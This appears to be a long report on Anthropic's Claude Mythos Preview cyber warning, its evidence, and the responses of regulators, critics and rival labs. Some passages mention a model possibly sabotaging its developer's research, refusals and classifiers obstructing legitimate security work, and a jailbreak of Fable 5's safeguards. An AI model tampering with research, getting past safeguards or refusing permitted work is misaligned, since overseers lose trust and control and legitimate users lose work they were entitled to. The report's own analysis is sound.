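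The comparison also stuck because some of the same people were involved. The Economist's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model* (2026) opened with GPT-2 and noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been OpenAI's research director in 2019. When Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted that Amodei and Clark were among the names on the GPT-2 announcement, and accused the people involved of repeating a routine. He wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle". These people's record is a good reason to doubt their sense of timing, but it has no bearing on whether a particular model can break into computers.

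Many retellings also repeated the 2019 headline as if OpenAI had written it. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* said OpenAI had declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", and Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) used the same words for Anthropic's initial view of its models. In November, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026) put the phrase in a headline about unreleased models at both companies. By then the label sometimes described real decisions. For example, Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cancelled a planned release on safety grounds in September.

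In a June Hacker News discussion started by AbuAssar, one commenter thought caution had been more reasonable in 2019, when nobody knew how fluent machine-written text would affect society, and called the Mythos warning a marketing gimmick. Another asked what a lab could publish that people would accept as genuine, and a third thought convincing people was almost impossible. The Decoder was less pessimistic, pointing out that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI in 2019, could cite thousands of software vulnerabilities as evidence for its claim.

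## Claude Mythos Preview: a warning, the alarm it caused and the evidence behind it

Anthropic had far more evidence for its warning about Claude Mythos Preview than OpenAI had for its warning about GPT-2, but outsiders could check very little of it on 7 April 2026. That day, the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the chief executives of some of the country's largest banks to discuss the danger. Security researchers and programmers argued for two months about whether the model deserved so much attention, and by June there was enough evidence to settle part of the argument.

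### Four documents in one day

Human error and a misconfigured website had already exposed the warning in a draft blog post, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In the draft, Anthropic predicted a wave of models whose ability to exploit software would "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

*Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's official announcement for general readers, claimed that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws an attacker could use), with at least one in each major operating system and browser. It claimed a leap in both finding flaws and writing exploits (working ways of using them). Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long and warned that the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

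*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), described the tests. The researchers put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet and asked the model, in a short paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where flaws might be and ran the program to test its guesses. Many copies worked at once on different files, and another copy then filtered out trivial findings. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

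The most striking result came from a test of exploiting flaws that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They disclosed in a footnote that the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. Like the radiation reading from the top of the stack at Three Mile Island, the number was correct for where it was measured, but it did not mean that the model had 181 ways into an ordinary user's computer. The post did report one exploit that combined four flaws to escape a browser's barriers.

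Carlini and colleagues also wrote that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. This suggests that the model can greatly increase what novices can do, but it is an anecdote about engineers at an AI company, not a trial with a comparison group.

The third document was Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the first it had published for a model it was not releasing generally. Anthropic wrote that it was withholding the model largely because of its hacking ability, and added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for hacking, did not require it to do so. The company relied on its own judgement, so outsiders had no published test for when the reason for withholding the model would no longer apply.

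The fourth document, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". This was the risk that the model would do serious harm on its own initiative, for example by tampering with Anthropic's research. The public warning was about people deliberately misusing the model, which the update did not assess. A reader who saw "severe" in one document and "very low" in another could easily have concluded that Anthropic was contradicting itself. The update also admitted errors in Anthropic's training, monitoring, evaluation and security. These admissions are easier to believe than the company's praise of its model because they are embarrassing.

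### What Anthropic held back

More than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched on 7 April, and describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic used coordinated disclosure, which means telling the people who can fix a danger before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. It promised to publish details of the vulnerabilities mentioned in its technical post within 135 days of reporting them to the software's developers.

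To show it was not bluffing, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of 15 documents. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Nobody can recover the file from its hash, and in practice nobody can produce a different file with the same hash. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the company had that exact document in April. Szilard's 1939 plan had a similar purpose, since journals would have recorded the dates of papers they were not yet printing.

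The hashes proved less than they seemed to. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that readers in April could not tell whether the files were empty. The hashes also covered only 15 documents, while the claim that had frightened people was about thousands of flaws.

### Who got the model

Eleven organisations besides Anthropic joined Project Glasswing at its launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and promised a public report within 90 days. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it.

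Choosing these partners made sense because a repair to Windows or Linux protects millions of people outside the project. But the announcement also gave the price partners would pay once the free credits ran out, reported the model's scores on programming tests, and argued that the United States and its allies had to keep a decisive lead in AI. Including the price could reinforce a reader's suspicion that the warning was advertising.

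### Bankers, finance ministers and regulators

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned bankers at short notice, including the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many were already in Washington for another meeting. The officials wanted to make sure banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions. None of Anthropic's examples concerned a bank's own software, although one browser exploit could have let a hacker's website read data from a victim's bank.

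Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had confirmed the meeting on television. Hassett also told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the decision as its own. The two accounts are compatible, but they left the public unsure who would decide when the model was safe to release.

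The Trump administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Its officials had little reason to help Anthropic sell a model, so their concern was more persuasive than a partner's praise. But it was not independent evidence if it was based on what Anthropic had told them.

The following week, Mythos dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Washington, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Finance ministers and central bankers had expected to discuss war in the Middle East, private credit and government debt. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called Mythos "a very serious challenge for all of us". Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic as a responsible company but thought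 no framework existed for governing such models.

Some European regulators and bankers complained that they had not been given enough information, because most of them could not test the model. One banking executive told reporters, "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious", but thought it was too early to know. The warning came close to causing undue alarm among these people, because they were responsible for defending a bank and could not examine the threat. The announcement should have included the useful advice that Carlini and colleagues gave near the end of their long technical post. They recommended that defenders without access search their own code with models already on sale, install security updates faster and prepare for more incidents.

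By 12 April, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) were holding urgent talks about Mythos with Britain's national cybersecurity agency, according to The Express Tribune's *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* (2026). They put the model on the agenda of a standing group of regulators and financial firms, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported. The group met on 22 April and said the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

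Three weeks later, the regulators were less reassuring. In a joint statement on 15 May, the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury warned that firms which had neglected basic security would become increasingly exposed. They told firms to ensure that directors understood the danger, fix more flaws and fix them faster, keep track of software from outside suppliers, and be able to recover quickly from disruption. The statement created no new duties, but Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) described it as a clear signal of how the FCA would apply its existing rules. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic also agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief the Financial Stability Board, a global body of financial regulators, on the weaknesses its model had found.

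### How much of the alarm led to repairs

Anthropic reported in its first update on Project Glasswing that, by 22 May, partners with access to the model had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said the model "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed".

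Most of this can't be credited to the public alarm, because many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement and could have repaired their software without any headlines. The warning's own effect is easier to isolate among organisations without access, but there is less evidence about them. S&P Global (2026) reported in May that the model was forcing banks to tighten their defences. The security executive Phil Venables told Axios, in *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), that companies which panicked at being shut out had turned to GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini and still found plenty of vulnerabilities. Anthropic released a tool, which also brings it revenue, for searching company code with its public models. Users patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with it in three weeks.

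The extra work fell heavily on software maintainers who had not asked for it. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In his blog post *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he described receiving more than one security report a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The reports were better than ever, and he was spending almost all his time on them. His wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. The increase had begun around March, before the announcement, so Mythos did not cause it. But Anthropic acknowledged in its update that its reports were adding to an overloaded system, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

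### The missing false-positive rate

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had published no false-positive rates (how often reported flaws aren't real) and no comparison with existing automated security tools. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she argued that refusing even a limited release for independent evaluation kept experts from checking the claims while making the company look responsible. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, complained that the 244-page system card never used "thousands" to describe vulnerabilities and gave no count of them.

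Khlaaf was right about the most important number. The closest thing to it in the technical post was a check on 198 reports, in which outside experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89 per cent of the time. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that, if the rest were similar, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity, but they said they could not be certain. Anthropic's announcement left out the condition and stated that the model had found thousands, much as British ministers had called beef safe without mentioning the precautions.

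Her other objections were only partly right. Anthropic did give the model to outside testers, including government bodies, though not to its critics. It also published a comparison, but with its own older models. Each model got one attempt at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 minor crashes, while Mythos Preview caused 595 and also took complete control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. The comparison was good evidence that Anthropic's models had improved, but it did not show what a security team would gain over the tools it already had.

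### Small models and isolated code

Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, tested whether finding these flaws required a restricted model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort), he gave small, cheap models code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes), spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that gave an attacker full control of a machine. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model reconstructed the whole chain of reasoning, but another wrongly described the code as robust.

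Fort had already isolated the faulty code, so the models did not have to find it among thousands of files. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that they had also received detailed context and hints. Fort had acknowledged that his tests did not show that small models could find and exploit a flaw unaided, but he argued that a well-designed system could narrow the search and that the system mattered more than the model. His company, AISLE, sells such a system, so he had a commercial interest in that conclusion too. But before the announcement, AISLE had found all 12 of the vulnerabilities fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

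A reader then suggested the better test of showing the models the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort ran six models three times each and published the results. The models wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten contain a serious flaw. A model that caught all ten but wrongly flagged two-thirds of the others would produce about 6,670 reports, only ten of them genuine. Repaired code closely resembles the faulty original, so a model would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary code. Even so, the experiment shows why Khlaaf wanted the false-positive rate, since detecting a flaw is of little use if nobody can pick it out from the false reports.

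The small models did worse at exploitation. The FreeBSD flaw left room for only about 304 bytes of an attacker's data, and the full attack needed more than 1,000. Mythos Preview had split the attack across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this, though several proposed other methods, which Fort did not test.

### One flaw in curl

Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation and signed a contract, but weeks later he still had no access. Someone else then ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report, which listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives that described documented behaviour, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

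Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", and saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier tools. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the easy mistakes were already gone when Mythos Preview searched the code. Stenberg acknowledged this, and warned that curl was only one program. He also praised the report's descriptions of about twenty lesser bugs, hardly any of which were false positives.

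According to his later figures, the curl team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for its next release by about late May, and the Mythos scan had found one of them. Other people, many of them using AI, were evidently still finding flaws in curl, so the scan's poor result doesn't show that there was nothing left to find. A single scan may have missed some flaws, and the model's advantage in finding them cannot have been very large.

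### What the British government's testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests of the model and published the results in April as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. On easier puzzles it was about as good as rival models, as UC Today pointed out in *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*

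The difference was bigger in a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

Nobody was defending AISI's simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The financial regulators left out that qualification in their May statement and said that current models "are already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve". Baker McKenzie's summary for its clients softened the claim by adding "may".

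In May the institute published a second set of results, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI), after Anthropic gave it a newer version of the model. This version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation in three of ten attempts, which the older version had failed to do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, the same as the older version of Mythos Preview. Glasswing partners were not using that older version, but some sceptics had compared it with GPT-5.5 and concluded that Anthropic's restricted model was no better than one OpenAI had launched without a catastrophe.

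### Seven months ahead, by one measure

The research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in June. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined results from about 15 tests into one score per model and drew a trend line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

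The estimate is less independent of Anthropic than it looks. Epoch AI named four sets of tests that contributed much of the lead. Anthropic created one and supported the development of two others. The fourth, AISI's simulations, also showed a clear jump, so the general conclusion is probably right, though the exact number of months is less certain.

Epoch AI could not say how large an advance the model was in finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142 per cent more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April, and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million of free searching, and a cheaper model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage was more that it made fewer false reports and was better at judging which flaws were serious. The ability to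 write exploits helps with both, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

Anthropic later gave its reasons for restricting the model in Cheng, Lucas and colleagues' *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026). Its researchers had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Fort and Stenberg had mainly questioned the model's ability to find flaws, which was the subject of the announcement's most quoted claim, so much of the dispute was about the weaker half of Anthropic's case.

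### The figures Anthropic published in May

In its update of 22 May, Anthropic published something close to the number Khlaaf had asked for. The company had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, and six outside security firms had checked most of the findings in the third row of the table below.

| Open-source findings by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model reported, of any severity | 23,019 |
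| Flaws it rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, findings that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Genuine flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 (14%) |

About one report in eleven was false, which is a good rate for automated searching. The severity ratings were less reliable. People confirmed only 69 per cent of the genuine flaws as high or critical, compared with 89 per cent agreement in April, but the two samples may have differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would prove serious, which assumes that the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones.

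The number of patches was low partly because most maintainers were still within their 90 days, and Anthropic probably missed some repairs that nobody had announced. But serious flaws also took two weeks to patch on average, and another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them. Glasswing's head start therefore helped defenders only to the extent that maintainers could repair flaws before similar models became widely available.

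### The release in June

In the same update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released Claude Mythos 5, which was slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. That month the public could use a model of the same class for the first time.

Anthropic had planned for this in April, when it promised to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. The safeguards include classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Because they also obstruct legitimate security work, Anthropic lets vetted professionals use its models with fewer of them. In October it expanded that programme to three levels of access and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. This is staged release by type of user rather than model size.

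The speed of the change in June was bound to puzzle people. Safeguards can improve in 18 days, especially if engineers have been working on them for months. But a company that has just called every existing safeguard inadequate should say in advance what result would change its mind, such as a limit on how many hacking requests get past the classifiers when experts disguise them. Otherwise sceptics will conclude that the danger was never serious, as they did when OpenAI released GPT-2.

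### What held up, and the numbers missing in April

Anthropic was right that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits. Its claim about thousands of serious flaws was also right, though in April it was projecting from a small sample. Its prediction that others would catch up was sound, since GPT-5.5 soon equalled the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. The claim that the model surpassed all but the most skilled humans is harder to judge. Mozilla thought it was as good as elite researchers at finding flaws, but nobody had shown that it could defeat an alert security team.

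The most useful missing number was the share of checked findings that were genuine, along with how many had been checked. Anthropic already had expert reviews of 198 reports, so it could have written that its model had flagged thousands of possible serious flaws, that experts had so far examined 198, and how many of those were real. Anthropic should also have said in the announcement that the Firefox test left out the sandbox, and AISI's first results needed a clear label showing which version of the model they described. It would have taken longer to compare fairly how many flaws Mythos Preview, an older model and ordinary security tools could each find on the same budget, but Anthropic could have promised that comparison by a certain date.

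None of these figures would have shown an attacker where a flaw was. Rival labs would have learned little from them that they could not infer from the announcement, in which Anthropic had already advertised a large technical lead. Anthropic had good reasons to keep the flaws secret, but those reasons did not apply to its error rate.

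## How rivals and governments responded to the Mythos warning

By mid-July 2026, OpenAI had put a model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, a Chinese lab had released one that it said came close to Anthropic's best public model, and the US government had made Anthropic withdraw its newest models for nearly three weeks. These events all came after the warning of 7 April, but some of what led to them had begun earlier.

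Commercial pursuit, defensive work and state intervention each need different evidence. A rival's admission would prove commercial pursuit, as would dated plans showing that it brought forward training, hiring or a release because of Mythos. A similar product a few weeks later is weak evidence, because labs often work on the same things at the same time. The best evidence of defensive work is a defender who cites the warning as the reason for protecting its systems and was not already doing so. State intervention is easier to trace because officials usually give reasons, although these may not be their real ones.

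| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI starts a trusted-access programme for cyber defenders |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview; a news report says OpenAI is already finishing a similar model |
| 14 April | OpenAI expands trusted access and introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| About 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 24 April | A US Treasury official says AI will be on the agenda when Donald Trump meets Xi Jinping |
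| 2 June | Trump signs an order on voluntary testing of advanced models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to both |
| 16 June | The Chinese lab Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| 25 June | News breaks that the government has asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its restriction on Anthropic |
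| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 16 July | The Chinese lab Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3 |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours of a mathematical breakthrough and starts its own attempt |

### OpenAI's answer to Mythos

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the Mythos warning as "fear-based marketing". As a competitor, he had an interest in saying so. He can't have meant that such models are harmless, because OpenAI had already rated its own GPT-5.4 "High" for hacking under its safety framework and was checking the identity of people who wanted fewer restrictions on security work.

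According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company's models refuse some requests that could come from either an attacker or a defender, but they refuse fewer from people who verify their identity. On 14 April OpenAI announced it was extending its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. The most thoroughly vetted users could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less and can check a compiled program for malicious code without its source code.

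OpenAI presented this as fairer than choosing partners by hand. Its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The article contrasted the plan with Anthropic's list of about 40 organisations. The contrast was weaker at first, when OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

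Defenders were already using OpenAI's products before the Mythos announcement, although the timing of the expansion, exactly a week afterwards, makes it look like a reply. Slashdot's *OpenAI To Limit New Model Release On Cybersecurity Fears* (2026) quotes an Axios story saying that OpenAI had started the programme in February and had committed $10 million in free use of its models. By mid-April, OpenAI's automated security tool had also contributed to repairs of more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities.

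The strongest evidence that the announcement didn't prompt OpenAI to chase Anthropic dates from 7 April. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* cited an unnamed source who said OpenAI was finalising a similar model, which it would give to a small set of companies through trusted access. OpenAI cannot have begun that model because of an announcement made the same day. The source may have meant GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of a model already on sale, or GPT-5.5, which came out about nine days later and equalled the first version of Mythos Preview in one of the British government's simulated attacks. OpenAI's post of 14 April referred to "our upcoming model release", so GPT-5.5 was probably well advanced too. By 7 May OpenAI was offering a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

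A smaller effect is still possible. Rivals were able to read about Mythos in the leaked draft before 7 April, and OpenAI could have brought a release forward by a few weeks without telling anyone. Only its internal schedules would show whether it did.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, told Axios that other companies would release similar models in six to 18 months, but OpenAI did so in about 16 days. It is more likely that Anthropic had overestimated its lead than that OpenAI had done six months of work in that time. Graham's forecast was useful to defenders, who needed to know how long they had, but it also showed competitors how far ahead Anthropic thought it was.

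### Racing a rumour about Navier–Stokes

OpenAI has openly described speeding up after hearing about a rival in only one case, its push on the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the equations that describe how fluids move can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute named it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000.

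OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. That day, it began trying a new internal model on all the open ones. Its AI agents soon solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. A group with about 10,000 agents working at once proved on 5 September that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents.

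OpenAI's account is much better evidence of pursuit than the release of GPT-5.5. OpenAI named the rumour as a cause, gave the date and described how it redirected its computing power. But it also cited the model's sharp improvement since training began on 28 August. OpenAI might well have tried the problems anyway, so the rumour explains why it started that Tuesday better than why it tried them at all.

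The rumour was also wrong. It came from work by Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. Like the American planners who believed in the missile gap, it had been racing to match an achievement its rival did not have.

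Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about whether the labs' tools were safe for unpublished research. OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It said anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. If that data did not help, an inaccurate rumour with no technical content was enough to redirect thousands of agents.

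Matching Mythos would have been harder. OpenAI already had the model it needed for Navier–Stokes and could start it the same day, while a lab without a comparable hacking model would have to train one. There was also no danger in the rumour that might have made OpenAI hesitate. The episode shows how quickly a lab can respond to news of a competitor's success, but it is much weaker evidence of how labs respond when that news comes with a reason for caution.

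### How Chinese writers and labs read the warning

Chinese commentators mostly believed the claims about Mythos, even though Anthropic does not offer its models in China and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep advanced chips out of the country. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions from April, described the mood as "slightly-grudging esteem". One Chinese security researcher thought it made sense to let big companies check their systems first, and reassured readers that the published flaws could not be used to empty their payment accounts.

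Others suspected a business plan. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined Amodei offering protection to companies that paid enough and shared Anthropic's values. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC worried that, because Glasswing excluded Chinese companies, Chinese security firms would have to find flaws in widely used open-source software by themselves, leaving banks, hospitals and power companies exposed for longer. They were partly too pessimistic, because Chinese users can also install public fixes for open-source programs.

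Founder Park also pointed out that withholding a model can slow rivals by preventing distillation, in which weaker labs train their models on a stronger model's answers. Chinese labs learned from Anthropic's announcement what was possible, but the restriction kept them from training on the model's output. Anyone measuring the effect of the warning would have to separate it from the effect of the restriction.

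The restriction also had a political drawback. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank, called the group with access an "exclusive AI club" and argued in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026) that this made it more urgent for China to develop technology it controlled. This is evidence that Mythos gave supporters of self-reliance a new argument, but not that anyone changed a budget. Chinese labs had already been under pressure to use domestic hardware since the American chip controls of October 2022.

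Z.ai's promise to match Mythos, which people sometimes cite as proof that the warning started a race, was a reply to Elon Musk on social media. Musk had predicted that China would probably have a model of Fable 5's class in the first quarter of 2027, and Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, answered that it "won't take that long", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says that China will have a Fable 5-class AI model* (2026). The exchange came after Washington cut off access to Fable 5. Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.2 on 16 June also seemed aimed at Washington. The company wrote that a handful of rules should not be able to withdraw advanced AI at any moment, as quoted in Gordon's *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (2026).

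A month later, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed that it performed competitively with Fable 5. Gordon reported that many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for another six months. Mythos may have spurred Moonshot on, but the forecasts may equally have been poor, as Graham's was about OpenAI. Moonshot's claim was also about general performance, and Anthropic had given Fable 5 safeguards to block the hacking abilities that made Mythos alarming. Showing that Mythos influenced Moonshot would require knowing when Moonshot planned and trained K3, and whether it changed those plans in April.

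### Fear of a weapon and renewed safety talks

Chinese officials worried that the United States could use Mythos as an offensive cyber weapon and resented having no access to it even for ordinary use, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and relayed in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. They were reportedly drafting countermeasures in case Washington acted first, including sanctions and adding American AI companies to a restricted list. Such measures would hardly hurt Anthropic, which does no business in China.

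Their fear was reasonable given what Anthropic had published, but the US government also contributed to it. When the government cut off foreigners' access to the model in June, it effectively confirmed that it considered the model a strategic asset. An official in Beijing who had dismissed the April announcement as advertising would have found the cutoff harder to dismiss.

The warning may also have helped restart talks between the US and China. The two governments had held only one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and the American side came away dissatisfied. On 24 April 2026, 17 days after the Mythos announcement, a US Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda of the coming summit between Trump and Xi. News reports then said the governments were considering regular discussions, with the American side led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had called in the bankers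 over Mythos.

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* considered Mythos a very important reason for this change. It suggested that if Washington slowed its own labs with safety reviews, it would want Beijing to slow Chinese labs too so that they did not catch up. This is a plausible reading of the timing, but no official is quoted as giving Mythos as the reason. The article also listed obstacles. Chinese experts feared that joint testing could be used to spy on their companies, and doubted that a future American government would keep its promises.

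Chinese leaders took the danger more seriously in speeches than in decisions about releases. AI guardrails came up at the summit in May, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models, and Xi called for systems to warn of AI risks and keep AI under human control. But he also praised open-source AI that month, and Moonshot launched K3, apparently without close government scrutiny, as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

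### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

Trump began his second term by cancelling his predecessor's order on AI safety, but by May 2026 his staff were discussing how to vet new models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that Mythos was the first model to cause panic, and that the Commerce Department had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This is the best evidence that the warning changed government policy, since the administration reversed a position it had held for over a year. But officials were also reacting to GPT-5.5 and to Anthropic's private briefings. The order that Trump signed on 2 June kept testing voluntary and ruled out compulsory licences.

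A week later Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. *The Once And Future Fable #2*, by the blogger thezvi, quoted an Axios report in which a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

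Then researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials. On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone.

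The letter imposed the requirement at once, without the usual public consultation. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought the legal basis plausible but untested. His *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the government had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips, but never to control access to a model. A person who uses a model over the internet does not receive a copy of it, so it is far from clear that anything has been exported.

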